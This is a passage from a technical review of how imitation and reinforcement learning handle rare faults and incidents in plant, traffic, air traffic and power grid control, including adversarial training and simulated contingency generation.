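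*One policy to rule them all*, a 2025 paper by Gong and colleagues cited by Kim and Kim, applies an ensemble of cloned controllers to several kinds of nuclear accident.

### Searching for a recovery instead of copying one

When no good demonstration exists, a program can search for a response in a simulator. Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka (2019), in *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures*, took this approach because experienced operators in Japan are retiring and the industry expects a shortage. Their simulator models a plant that makes vinyl acetate, a raw material for glues and paints, and includes 36 malfunctions, from pump failures to heavy rain.

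The design divides the work between two programs. A planner uses if-then knowledge from the plant's manuals to decide which equipment to adjust and in what order, and explains its choices. A reinforcement-learning program then finds how far to adjust the equipment by trying different values in the simulator. A human operator reads the explanation and decides whether to follow the procedure.

In the test, the pressure of the ethylene feed jumped to 120% of normal, which disturbed the pressure in a vaporiser downstream. Once a minute for half an hour, the learning program could change the target of the feedback loop that controls this pressure. The reward for each minute was

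max(0, 1 − 50 · |s − 0.784|)

where s is the vaporiser pressure and 0.784 its normal value. A deviation of 0.02 or more therefore earned nothing. The learned procedure brought the pressure back to normal within a few minutes, while the feedback loop with its usual settings had not settled after 30.

This shows that a search can find a recovery nobody has demonstrated. It doesn't show that the recovery is better than a person's, because an experienced operator would probably also have changed the loop's target. The planner was not yet connected, so the search also relied on the researchers, who did the planner's reasoning by hand and told the learning program which single setting to change. They tested one of the 36 malfunctions. When they varied its size and timing, the program's rewards tended to rise with training, but they did not report how it compared with the feedback loop in these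 cases.

Kim and Kim (2026) also searched for responses, using reinforcement learning to train six cooperating programs to run the steam generators of a small simulated reactor. The programs are rewarded for bringing flows of water and steam back into balance, and don't have to identify the fault first. Because they never learned from operators, they can't pick up an operator's misreading of the alarms. When a feedwater pump weakened, the programs started another pump, and when a heat-exchanger tube ruptured, they opened a bypass valve. In both cases the flow of water moved back towards normal.

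Kim and Kim hope this approach will cope with faults nobody anticipated, but they trained it on only these two faults, with random severity and speed of onset, and tested it on the same two. Adding more faults will take time. The reactor simulator becomes unstable above about twice real speed, so they had to run ten copies in parallel to collect enough experience.

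## What has imitation achieved in traffic control, and what happens during incidents?

At traffic signals, imitation mainly gives reinforcement learning a better starting point. A controller that first copies a simple rule avoids the long queues that early trial and error would cause. On a simulated motorway, a small share of cars learned to smooth stop-and-go traffic by copying an expert that could see further ahead. None of the three studies behind these results tested crashes, closed lanes, failed detectors, emergency vehicles or evacuations. Most evidence on how learned signal controllers perform during incidents comes from reinforcement learning, and it is mixed.

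### What a signal controller sees and chooses

A signal controller usually receives the number of cars queuing in each lane, how long they have waited, and which phase is green. A phase is a set of movements that can safely have green together. *LibSignal* (Mei, Lei and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cyclic controllers, which keep the current phase or move to the next in a fixed order, from acyclic ones, which can pick any phase. Acyclic control is more flexible but may cope worse with a failed detector. If a broken detector reports that a lane is empty, an acyclic controller might never give that lane green, whereas a cyclic one still reaches it in turn.

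The expert is usually a program, either an existing signal plan or a rule such as MaxPressure, which favours movements with long queues before the junction and short ones after it. Researchers copy these programs to give reinforcement learning a starting point, as in the power grid competitions, and not to gain speed, since the programs already run instantly.

The controller chooses only among phases without conflicting movements, so even a badly trained one can't request green for two crossing streams. The junction's conflict monitor guards against electrical faults that would show green to both. A wrong choice therefore mostly causes delay, which can still be dangerous if it holds up an ambulance or if a queue grows back onto a motorway.

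### Starting from a switching rule

Huo, Tao and Hu (2019), in *Tensor-based Cooperative Control for Large Scale Multi-intersection Traffic Signal*, trained a network with DAgger to copy a one-line rule, then improved it by reinforcement learning. The rule moves to the next phase if

0.13 · N_red > N_green

where N_green is the number of cars below 30 km/h in the lanes with green, and N_red the number in the lanes with red. With ten slow cars at the green light, the signal changes once there are 77 slow cars elsewhere. At a single junction, imitation stopped when the network agreed with the rule on 90% of decisions.

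| Controller at one junction | Average wait, light traffic (s) | Heavy traffic (s) | Unbalanced traffic (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan, 20-second phases | 18.1 | 52.0 | 36.2 |
| Switching rule | 8.8 | 37.7 | 17.2 |
| Imitation only | 8.7 | 38.9 | 16.7 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 7.6 | 36.0 | 15.7 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.6 | 34.7 | 12.0 |

Imitation alone performed within about 3% of the rule. Adding reinforcement learning cut the wait in unbalanced traffic by about another 30%. In the simulation, the controller knew every car's position, drivers obeyed the law and there were no pedestrians.

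The rule would probably work badly in a crash. If a crash blocks the lanes that have the green light, the cars behind it stay slow and N_green stays high. The rule then holds the green for a queue that can't move, and switches only when nearly eight times as many slow cars are waiting elsewhere. DAgger would train the network to do the same, because the rule would label each of these states "keep the green".

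### FitLight

*FitLight* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removes the separate imitation stage. At every junction, a rule called MaxHP runs alongside the learner. The learner's choice controls the signals, while the rule's choice becomes the label for that state, much as in DAgger. MaxHP scores each car higher if it is near the junction, is moving slowly, or has spent much of its trip waiting. It adds up the scores in each entry lane, subtracts those in the matching exit lane, and gives green to the phase with the highest total. The junctions also pool their training updates.

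The training loss combines both kinds of learning:

L = α · L_reinforcement + (1 − α) · L_imitation

with α equal to 0.001 times the number of the current training run. Ye and colleagues describe this as a gradual transition to reinforcement learning, but α reaches only 0.2 after their 200 runs. Imitation therefore keeps 80% of the nominal weight, although the two losses may differ in scale.

The table compares FitLight with its expert, plain reinforcement learning, and InitLight, an earlier method that imitates recorded expert runs before it is installed. Both road networks have 16 junctions.

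| Controller | Travel time in Hangzhou, first run (s) | After training (s) | Synthetic grid, first run (s) | After training (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxHP rule | 362 | 362 | 267 | 267 |
| Reinforcement learning | 813 | 359 | 1,298 | 315 |
| InitLight | 331 | 334 | 262 | 238 |
| FitLight | 322 | 306 | 215 | 190 |

The first run matters most for a controller that learns on real streets, because drivers would experience its delays. In Hangzhou, imitation cut the average travel time in that run from 813 seconds to 322. After training, FitLight had the lowest travel time of these four controllers on eight of the nine test datasets, and InitLight was slightly faster on the other.

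FitLight also beat MaxHP in the first run on all nine datasets, which is odd because its network was almost purely imitating MaxHP. Ye and colleagues credit the strong start to pooled updates, which would help the network match the MaxHP rule sooner but don't explain how it did better.

MaxHP's signal choice during an incident would depend on where the blockage was. Cars stuck behind a crash just before the junction are close, slow and waiting, so they would score highly and keep getting a green light they couldn't use. If the crash were just beyond the junction, the exit lane's score would rise, and the rule would correctly give the green light to other traffic.

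### Turning a learned controller into a formula

Imitation can also come after reinforcement learning. In *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to propose short formulas that score each signal phase. They selected the formulas that best reproduced a trained controller's choices while keeping travel times low. An engineer could read such a formula and work out in advance how it would treat a blocked lane.

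The original controllers often transferred badly between cities. When Xie and colleagues moved three of them from Manhattan to Los Angeles, average travel times rose by 52%, 21% and 2%. The formulas generally transferred better. These tests changed the road layout. Others shifted departure times by up to a minute, a much milder change than closing a road.

### Signals with blocked lanes

In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) blocked randomly chosen lanes with stationary vehicles twice per simulated hour. Drivers who learned of a blockage could reroute, and those near it slowed to 8 km/h. The learned controllers used reinforcement learning without imitation, but the study also tested the kinds of rules that imitation studies use as experts.

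The table includes IDQN, in which each junction learns independently, and a greedy rule that gives green to the phase with the most approaching cars. IDQN's results come from its best stretch of training, and for the incident columns that training included incidents.

| Controller | Travel time on 16-junction grid (s) | With incidents (s) | Ingolstadt, 21 junctions (s) | With incidents (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
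| Fixed plan | 205 | 214 | 295 | 309 |
| Greedy rule | 145 | 161 | 302 | 334 |
| MaxPressure | 160 | 182 | 551 | 551 |
| IDQN | 146 | 192 | 243 | 263 |

On the grid, IDQN matched the greedy rule in normal traffic but was 31 seconds slower than it during incidents. In Ingolstadt, IDQN remained the fastest of the four. MaxPressure took almost twice as long as the fixed plan there even on normal days, so a controller that began by copying MaxPressure would have made traffic worse at first.

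In another test on the grid, Nguyen and colleagues trained IDQN without incidents and then introduced them. Travel time rose from about 150 seconds to nearly 400, far worse than under the fixed plan, then gradually fell with further training.

Training controllers on incidents did not reliably improve their performance during incidents. Nguyen and colleagues report that controllers trained without incidents often did better during them than controllers trained with them. They suspect that the controllers trained with incidents had overfitted to the particular places and severities in their training data. An earlier single-junction study that they cite found that training on incidents did help.

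Another likely reason is that the controllers received no information about the incident. A long queue may come from heavy demand or from a crash, and more green time relieves only the first kind. Adding demonstrations of incidents may therefore help little unless the controller also receives information that distinguishes the two.

A later study from the same group, *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026), tests a controller that plans ahead with a learned model of traffic. The controller immediately receives the location of an incident and the number of lanes it blocks. In every incident scenario, it had the lowest average travel time of all the controllers tested. In the Ingolstadt-sized network of 21 junctions, its travel time was 13% below that of a MaxPressure controller with the same measurements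 of queues further back from the junction.

Those measurements matter because detectors often cover only the short turning lanes at the stop line. A controller that minimises the queues it can measure may hold cars further back, out of the detectors' range. The planner does not learn by imitation, but it could serve as a software expert that labels simulated blockages. It would probably perform worse on real streets, where crash reports can arrive late or give the wrong location.

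Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe a 2024 system that handles failed detectors by replacing its learned controller with a simple cyclic one when measurement quality drops.

### Police officers and ambulances

*Virtual Traffic Police* (Wei, Wang and Yang, 2026) reports that when an incident disrupts a junction, a police officer typically goes there and takes over the signal. The officer's decisions would make valuable demonstrations, but detector data omits much of what an officer responds to, such as a driver waving or a fire engine trying to turn.

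*Retrieval Augmented Generation-Enhanced Distributed LLM Agents for Generalizable Traffic Signal Control* (2025) describes storing some of that context for emergency vehicles. Each stored case records the traffic, the emergency vehicle's state, the phase an expert chose and what happened next. A language model draws on these cases when an emergency vehicle approaches. The approach depends on a similar stored case, and Wei and colleagues point out that many incidents have none.

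Wei and colleagues instead let a language model adjust the settings of an ordinary signal controller, for example by lowering the assumed capacity of a blocked lane. The controller still makes each decision, which limits the damage from a wrong answer from the model, though a badly wrong capacity could still give green time to a blocked road.

### Cars that smooth stop-and-go waves

On a busy motorway, one driver brakes slightly, the next brakes harder, and a wave of stopping traffic travels backwards. A few automated cars can damp these waves by driving steadily at the speed of the traffic further ahead. In *Learning energy-efficient driving behaviors by imitating experts*, Kreidieh, Fu and Bayen (2022) wrote an expert program that does this using data on traffic speeds down the road. They trained a network to copy the program using only the car's own speed, the speed of the car in front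 and the gap between them, all of which the car can observe itself. The network also received five earlier observations, taken two seconds apart, from which it could infer what traffic ahead was doing.

The original expert drove at the downstream speed U whenever the gap in front was large, which became a problem only when a network was trained to imitate it. Early in training, the network often drove too slowly and let the car in front pull away. DAgger then used the expert's action, driving at U, as the correct response. If the car in front was also travelling at U, the gap never closed.

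DAgger's guarantee is useful only if the expert can repair a mistake cheaply, and this expert did not repair it at all. It had never needed to, because it did not fall behind in the first place. Kreidieh and colleagues therefore changed its commanded speed for large gaps to

U + 0.001 · (gap − threshold)²

with speeds in metres per second and distances in metres. A car that has fallen 50 metres beyond the threshold now drives 2.5 metres per second faster than U, and the extra speed fades as it catches up. Without this change, the network learned to leave large gaps. Human drivers changed lanes around them, the neighbouring lanes became denser, and the waves continued.

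With the altered expert and 5% of cars automated, the network came very close to the program it copied:

| Traffic on a simulated mile of motorway | Fuel economy (miles per gallon) | Average acceleration or braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers only | 29.6 | 0.604 |
| With expert cars | 34.5 | 0.242 |
| With imitating cars | 34.4 | 0.240 |
| With imitating cars, no earlier observations | – | 0.278 |

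Traffic flow fell by only about 2%. Kreidieh and colleagues also varied the share of automated cars and how human drivers accelerated and changed lanes. The network still improved on human-driven traffic wherever the expert did, although large changes in driver behaviour widened the gap between the network and the expert.

A crash would be a harder test, because the network infers conditions ahead from the recent movement of the car in front. A collision half a mile away doesn't affect that car's movement until the slowdown reaches it. The expert would receive the lower downstream speed earlier, so it could start slowing down sooner.

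A wrong action here can also injure people directly. The expert commands a stop if the gap falls below a safety distance, which is about 38 metres when the car is closing at 10 metres per second. The network only approximates this behaviour. Automatic emergency braking acts separately and can prevent or soften some collisions, but it can't reliably prevent all of them at motorway speeds.

### Air traffic and rail

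Air traffic controllers keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) report in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that existing tools predict conflicts, but no operational system automates the controllers' decisions. They tested two prototypes in simulation, neither of which learns from logs of controllers' instructions. One follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and the other uses optimisation.

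Copying air traffic controllers is an old idea. *An Autonomous Free Airspace En-route Controller using Deep Reinforcement Learning Techniques* (2020) describes a well-known algorithm by Heinz Erzberger, designed to mimic how controllers resolve conflicts. More recent work learns from recorded traffic, but *Learning to Explain Air Traffic Situation* (2025) argues that models of individual instructions miss how all the flights in a sector depend on one another.

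Differences between controllers can make imitation dangerous. If half of the controllers resolve a conflict by turning an aircraft 10 degrees left and the other half turn it 10 degrees right, a network trained with squared error learns the average, which is to fly straight on into the conflict. Treating each heading change as a separate option avoids this. *Multi-label Classification of Aircraft Heading Changes Using Neural Network to Resolve Conflicts* (2021) does so with simulated conflicts labeled with the controller's instruction. It leaves out wind and weather, so it does not show how the network would handle a storm. Another approach is to learn each controller's preferences, and *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (2022) lists a 2019 conflict solver that incorporates them.

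Because real near-conflicts are rare, researchers create them in simulators. Starting each simulation shortly before a conflict would save training time, but the learner would get no practice at preventing the conflict earlier. Carvell and colleagues explain that trainee controllers learn to give instructions that keep aircraft separated even if no further instruction follows. Two airliners flying head-on at 450 knots get 15 nautical miles closer every minute, so a learner that always started one minute before a conflict would practise resolving imminent conflicts more than planning ahead.

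An error in air traffic control can lead directly to a collision. Airliners carry a separate system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is dangerously close, but it is a last resort and does not maintain normal separation. Rail dispatching is closer to traffic signal control, because interlocking equipment stops a dispatcher from setting conflicting routes for two trains. A learned dispatcher's mistakes would therefore mostly cause delays.

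## Can simulated and adversarial contingencies replace the missing demonstrations?

Simulated contingencies can replace many of the missing demonstrations when the expert is a program, because researchers can simulate a fault and record the program's response. This kind of scenario augmentation has worked on the 14-substation grid, where a network trained on outages of two particular lines failed about a third as often during those outages as a network trained without them.

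To replace the missing demonstrations, researchers need to generate a rare situation, find a correct action for it, decide how much weight to give it in training, and check that it is realistic. Most work on contingency generators covers only the first step, producing outages. Studies that train grid controllers against simulated attacks have mostly used reinforcement learning instead of imitation.

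### Going through the list

Researchers can list all the single-line outages. A grid with 186 lines has 186 of them, but it has 17,205 possible pairs and 1,055,240 triples. The N-1 expert on the 14-substation grid took 4.7 seconds per decision. At that speed, an expert could respond to all the single outages in about 15 minutes, all the pairs in about 22 hours and all the triples in about 57 days. The expert would be slower on a larger grid.

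Outages have to be simulated separately for each pattern of demand and generation, and a large grid has too many patterns to cover them all. *Efficient Database Generation for Data-driven Security Assessment of Power Systems* (Thams, Venzke and colleagues, 2018) counts the possible generator settings in steps of one megawatt. A 14-node grid with five generators has about 2.5 million for each pattern of demand, and a 162-node grid has about 7 × 10^29. Beyond single outages in a few typical states, researchers therefore have to choose what to simulate.

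### Sampling near the security boundary

Thams and colleagues concentrate on the security boundary, which separates states that meet the grid's security requirements from states that don't. One requirement is that oscillations die away quickly enough after a small disturbance. For each way in which the grid can oscillate, the damping ratio is

ζ = −σ / √(σ² + ω²)

where σ is the rate at which the oscillation grows (negative if it shrinks) and ω is its frequency in radians per second. The lowest ratio decides whether the grid passes. With a required ratio of 3%, only 1,457 of the 2.5 million states lay within a quarter of a percentage point of the boundary. A program that classifies those correctly should find the others easy.

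Importance sampling is a common way to look for such states. It draws a first sample, finds out where the interesting states are, and draws more from there. But a random first sample of 1,000 states from this grid would contain none of the 1,457 more than half the time. Thams and colleagues use directed walks instead:

1. They spread starting points evenly over the possible states.
2. They discard regions where even a relaxed version of the grid's equations has no solution. The relaxed version allows everything the real grid allows and more, so the real grid has no solution there either.
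3. From each remaining point, the program moves in the direction that brings it to the boundary fastest, and takes smaller steps as it gets close.
4. It evaluates many states near the boundary and stores them.

This took less than a tenth of the time that importance sampling needed for similar results.

Operating records consist almost entirely of secure states, while artificial states chosen at random are mostly insecure. In *A Dataset Generation Toolbox for Dynamic Security Assessment*, Giraud, Charles and colleagues (2025) therefore collect secure and insecure states close to the boundary between them. They found that a decision tree trained on these samples could also classify states far from the boundary.

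These programs label states as secure or insecure and do not choose actions. For a controller, the equivalent boundary is where the expert's best action changes. De Jong and colleagues' first network made many of its errors there. Researchers with a software expert could search for this boundary directly. If the expert does nothing at a line loading of 92% and splits a substation at 98%, they can query it at 95% and keep halving the interval where the action changes. None of these studies applied this search to a controller.

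### Adding noise to the expert's actions

Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, generate smaller departures from normal operation by disturbing the expert:

1. The expert runs the system while a program adds a little noise to each action. The expert has to correct the effects, and the researchers record the actions the expert intended.
2. A controller learns from these demonstrations.
3. The researchers measure how far the controller's actions lie from the expert's, and set the noise to a similar size.
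4. They collect more demonstrations with the new noise and train again.

For a single continuous setting and normally distributed noise, the variance in step 3 is the average of

(controller's setting − expert's setting)²

which they then rescale to the error they expect from the finished controller.

The noise should resemble the controller's errors because the expert then visits the situations that the controller will reach. Let L_E be the controller's expected total loss over T steps in the situations from the noisy expert runs, and L_C its loss in the situations it reaches by itself. If the loss at each step lies between 0 and 1, then

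|L_E − L_C| ≤ T · √(D/2)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two distributions of runs differ. *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021), which builds on DART, traces this bound to a standard result called Pinsker's inequality. Without noise, D is infinite if the controller ever does something that the expert never would, and the bound is useless.

On simulated walking robots, DART performed as well as DAgger, and for the most complex robot it needed as little as a third of DAgger's computing time. The noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5% during data collection, whereas the half-trained controllers that DAgger has to run earned 80% less than the expert. When four human supervisors taught a real robot to grasp objects in clutter, the robot did 62% better on average with DART than with behaviour cloning.

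Noise injection is one of the few remedies that can work with a human expert, because the expert doesn't have to label anything afterwards. A process plant might tolerate a small random variation in a valve setting, but a grid operator is unlikely to accept random breaker operations.

But a controller trained with small noise learns to recover from small errors. Suppose a controller's valve settings are typically off by two percentage points, so DART adds noise with that standard deviation. A valve stuck 20 points from its commanded position is ten standard deviations out, so the noise would almost never produce it. The noise also changes at every step, while the fault persists. To get demonstrations of that fault, someone has to add it to the simulator.

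### Learned generators

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from training examples, and can then turn pure noise into new examples that resemble them. In *A Diffusion-based Generative Machine Learning Paradigm for Dynamic Contingency Screening*, Tran, Muknahallipatna and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model to propose dangerous line outages for a given state of the grid.

To make the training data, they varied demand at random, removed a random line, and calculated how far demand could rise before voltage collapsed. They kept the 10% of cases with the smallest margin. They then ranked each outage that the model proposed against all possible single outages in the same state:

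| Grid | Possible single outages | Proposed outages that ranked in the worse half |
|---|---|---|
| 14 nodes | 18 | 100% |
| 30 nodes | 38 | 99% |
| 118 nodes | 186 | 83% |

Random choice would score about 50%. On the largest grid, the proposals most often ranked between fifth and twentieth, so the model often missed the very worst outages. It seems better to simulate all 186 when building a training set.

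A learned generator is more useful for multiple outages, where there are too many combinations to check them all. *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies* (Mai, Xiao and Weng, 2026) trained a graph network on single outages to predict severity. It used the network to select the cases predicted to be most severe from many random combinations, then calculated their actual severity with a power-flow solver. Finally, it trained a diffusion model on the results, giving more weight to severe cases.

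On the 118-node grid, with between 2 and 15 lines out, they generated 200 contingencies for each of 200 grid states. They measured severity by adding the largest change in a line's flow to the largest voltage deviation. The 50 worst generated contingencies had an average severity of about 430, compared with 250 for the 50 worst random combinations. Over all 200, the averages were about 310 and 130. On a 39-node grid, simulating every combination of six outages took 197 minutes, while generating and checking 200 took about half a second.

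The graph network was trained only on single outages, which could be a serious weakness. In the earlier example of a city that draws 180 megawatts over three lines, losing one line is safe but losing two is not. Such a network may rate the double outage as harmless, and the diffusion model would then never train on it. Mai and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge of single outages is not enough because outages interact.

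They also offer a guarantee. If each generated contingency has probability p of being severe, then the probability that B independent ones include no severe case is (1 − p)^B. To keep this below δ, an operator needs

B ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, B is 90. Mai and colleagues estimate p from past grid states, but it may be lower in an unusual state, and then 90 samples would be too few. More importantly, a sample of size B is only very likely to include at least one severe case. If a grid has 40 dangerous combinations, the 90 samples could miss 39 of them.

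The paper's theorem giving a stronger guarantee can't be right as stated. If the generator is perfect and 10% of its contingencies are severe, the theorem implies that at least 90% of the contingencies in a long enough list would almost certainly be severe. The proof seems to leave out a factor of p.

### Who supplies the correct action?

Neither diffusion model chooses a remedial action, so researchers need an expert to turn an outage into a demonstration. But the expert may not have an effective response. The greedy expert, for example, could not handle the loss of most low-voltage lines, and a controller trained to copy it in those states would learn actions that fail.

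Training happens in advance, so researchers can use a much slower and stronger expert than any control room could, and give it more kinds of action. Suppose the city on three lines draws 240 megawatts and loses two of the lines. The remaining line can carry only 100 megawatts, so no switching action can help. But an optimiser that can also start the local power station and shed load will immediately find the solution of producing 40 megawatts locally and cutting off 100 megawatts of demand. Although this leaves some customers without power, it is a good demonstration because the alternative is to cut off everyone. The researchers can then simulate the next few hours to check that the action worked.

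Human experts can also answer in a training simulator, but they are slow and, like the volunteers in the formaldehyde plant, often wrong.

If no expert copes, reinforcement learning may find a response that another controller can copy. Peter and Korkali (2024), in *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a controller on a 14-substation grid with 25% more demand than usual. They tested it on combinations of one to five initial outages, while an opponent kept disconnecting lines:

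| Initial outages | Steps survived by the controller (of 100) | Steps survived with no action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.1 | 70.2 |
| 2 | 99.0 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 99.1 | 15.3 |
| 4 | 99.1 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 99.1 | 0.9 |

The controller did slightly better with five lines out than with one, which is odd. It may just have reconnected the lines, in which case a simple rule might have done as well. Peter and Korkali compared the controller only with doing nothing, so it is hard to say whether its actions are worth copying.

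### How much weight should an emergency get?

Even with correct actions, adding emergencies to the training data changes what the controller does on ordinary days. Suppose a log has 100,000 decisions, including 100 from emergencies that call for load shedding, and the measurements do not always show which is which:

| Measurements | Ordinary situations | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 98,890 | 5 |
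| Slightly unusual | 1,000 | 25 |
| Very unusual | 10 | 70 |

If each emergency counts w times as much as an ordinary situation, a well-trained controller sheds load whenever w times the number of emergencies in that row exceeds the number of ordinary situations. The weight then has these effects:

| Weight w | Emergencies handled | False alarms | Ordinary decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 10 | 99.99% |
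| 100 | 95 | 1,010 | 98.99% |
| 20,000 | 100 | 99,900 | 0% |

The log covers 347 days, at one decision every five minutes. Raising the weight from 1 to 100 lets the controller handle 25 more emergencies, but false alarms increase from one every five weeks to about three a day. This is worthwhile only if missing an emergency is more than 40 times as bad as shedding load unnecessarily. Operators would probably also stop trusting the controller.

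Adding simulated emergencies to the training data has the same effect as giving emergencies extra weight. Giraud and colleagues recommend a balance of secure and insecure states, which makes sense for locating the boundary between them. But if half of this controller's training data were emergencies, each would count 999 times as much as it does in the log. Engineers can correct for this by giving the simulated cases less weight, based on how often such emergencies happen and how much harm a mistake would do.

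Better measurements can avoid the trade-off. If another sensor distinguished the 25 emergencies from the 1,000 ordinary situations that look like them, the controller could handle both correctly at any reasonable weight. A lack of such measurements may be why training traffic signal controllers on incidents did not reliably help.

### Training against an opponent

Instead of choosing faults in advance, researchers can let an opponent choose them during training. In its general form, this is a game between two players:

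max_θ min_φ J(θ, φ)

J is the controller's expected total reward, and θ and φ are the parameters of the controller and the opponent. Training adjusts φ to produce the faults that lower J most for this controller, and adjusts θ to make J as high as possible under those faults.

Training a controller against an opponent that always chooses the worst fault ignores how likely each fault is. Suppose controller A survives every outage of line 1 and 60% of outages of line 2, while controller B survives 85% of both. B scores higher under this objective because its worst case is 85%, compared with 60% for A. But if 99 out of 100 outages affect line 1 and the rest affect line 2, A survives 99.6% of all outages and B only 85%. This kind of training can therefore make a controller less reliable in practice.

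In *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020) describe an opponent they built at RTE for one of the L2RPN competitions. Once a day, at a random time, it disconnects one of ten power lines for four hours. It is more likely to choose lines that are carrying more than usual. For example, a line that averages 40% of its limit but is now at 80% is twice as likely to be chosen as a line at its usual 70%. This makes the attacks harmful while still spreading them over all ten lines.

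They then compared controllers from the competition that included this opponent with controllers from another competition that had no opponent. The scores use the same scale as in the soft-label study, with 0 for doing nothing and 80 for completing every scenario.

| Controller | Score without opponent | Score with opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Entry A, from the competition with the opponent | 71.21 | 61.05 |
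| Entry B, from the same competition | 63.97 | 52.42 |
| Entry C, from the same competition | 73.73 | 45.00 |
| Entry D, from the competition without it | 58.21 | 19.10 |
| Rule that reconnects lines | 25.75 | 10.76 |

Entry D lost two-thirds of its score when the opponent was present, while the others lost between 14% and 39%. This suggests that training against the opponent helped, but Omnes and colleagues caution that they had only one strong controller from the other competition. Entries A, B and C also scored higher without attacks, so they may simply be better controllers.

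A further test measured how well the controllers prepared for outages. At every step, the researchers simulated the loss of each of the ten lines and checked for overloads, giving most of the weight to the worst cases. Entry A did clearly better than the others. Entries B and C did about as well as the rule that only reconnects lines, so their good scores probably came from reacting well after an attack. The opponent could attack only lines whose maintenance outages the controllers had already encountered, so these results don't show what the controllers would do if they lost a different line.

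*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) sets three rules for the opponent in the 2021 competition. It should not be so aggressive that the task becomes unrealistic, entrants should not be able to predict it, and it should treat them all equally. Attacks now came about once a day on average, instead of exactly once a day, and lasted between two and eight hours. The opponent still attacked the same ten lines, one at a time. The two best entries each completed 16 of the 24 test weeks, and some of their failures came right after an attack on a high-voltage line.

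### An opponent that learns

In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained the opponent too. The opponent gained reward whenever the controller lost it, and could disconnect a power line every 50 steps, or about every four hours. It could not attack lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout. The researchers tested winning controllers from the 2020 competitions against it. One controller that survived all 864 steps (three days) without attacks lasted 104 steps against random attacks and 7 against the trained opponent.

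Training the opponent and the controller in turn is slow and doesn't always make the controller more robust, so Pan and colleagues kept the opponent fixed while they retrained another of the winners. The table shows how many of the 864 steps each version survived:

| Opponent in training | No attacks | Random attacks | Random attacks on loaded lines | Learned opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
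| Random | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Random, favouring loaded lines | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Training against the learned opponent improved the controller's performance against every kind of attack, and also on days without attacks. Extra training on emergencies therefore does not always make ordinary performance worse, at least for a controller that can still improve at both. Training on random attacks was much less effective. The controller trained that way scored −85.7 against the learned opponent, on a scale from −100 to 100, while the original controller scored −76.5.

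Even the best version lasted little more than a day against the same learned opponent it had faced in training. Pan and colleagues did not train a new opponent to look for that version's remaining weaknesses.

The learned opponent also worked against controllers it had not trained on. It cut one controller's survival time from 451 steps to 98 and another's from 128 to 27, so it had apparently learned which lines matter to the grid and not just one controller's quirks. The controller it had trained on performed far better without attacks than the one that survived 451 steps, but lasted only 18 steps under attack, compared with 98. Selecting between those two by their performance without attacks would therefore have favored the more fragile one.

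Omnes et al. and Pan et al. designed their methods for reinforcement learners, which don't need an expert to show them what works after an attack. But a learned opponent that works against many controllers could also be a good source of contingencies for imitation learning. It would find the dangerous outages, and a software expert would label the states that follow. None of these grid studies has tried adding an opponent to DAgger in this way.

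### Attacking a controller that learned by imitation

In *ARC*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021) trained a network to follow another car on a motorway by imitating a simulator's built-in driver, which stays two seconds behind. An opponent drove the car in front and tried to cause a collision. The researchers limited the opponent's speed and braking so that a good driver could avoid every crash.

They then trained the network and its opponents together. The network's loss was

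−L_opponent + λ · |a − a_imitation|

so it improved by making the opponent's loss L_opponent larger. The last term penalised it for choosing an action a that differed from the original network's action in the same situation, which kept it from forgetting how to drive normally. To test each version, the researchers trained new opponents against it, for 2,500 episodes each:

| Training after imitation | Average gap in ordinary driving (s) | Collisions in ordinary driving | Collisions with a new opponent |
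|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99 | 0 | 800 |
| One fixed opponent, no penalty | 21.08 | 0 | 0 |
| One fixed opponent | 3.30 | 55 | 2,490 |
| One opponent that adapts | 2.02 | 0 | 1,150 |
| 5 that adapt | 1.99 | 0 | 456 |
| 10 that adapt | 1.99 | 0 | 224 |
| 25 that adapt | 1.99 | 0 | 78 |
| 50 that adapt | 1.99 | 0 | 320 |

The original network never crashed in ordinary driving but crashed in about a third of episodes with a new opponent. Adversarial training without the penalty produced a car that stayed nearly 600 metres behind the one in front. That is safe but not very useful, and a grid controller that sheds load at the first sign of trouble would have the same problem.

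When trained with the penalty against a single fixed opponent, the network learned to beat that opponent but crashed in almost every episode with a new one. Training against 25 opponents that kept adapting reduced collisions by 90% and left ordinary driving unchanged. Training against 50 gave a worse result, possibly because each opponent got a smaller share of the same total training.

Training against many opponents is therefore a good way to keep a controller from overfitting to one. But all 25 opponents attacked by changing the speed of the car in front, so the study does not show that the network would cope with failing brakes or a faulty radar. Kuutti and colleagues also did not record what the built-in driver would have done in the dangerous situations. Because that driver is a program, they could have done so and tested whether the extra demonstrations work as well as adversarial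 training.

### Adversarial imitation learning

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) has a similar name but solves a different problem. Kuutti and colleagues describe it as a contest between a controller and a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator classifies pairs of situations and actions as coming from either the controller or the expert. The controller learns to produce pairs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's.

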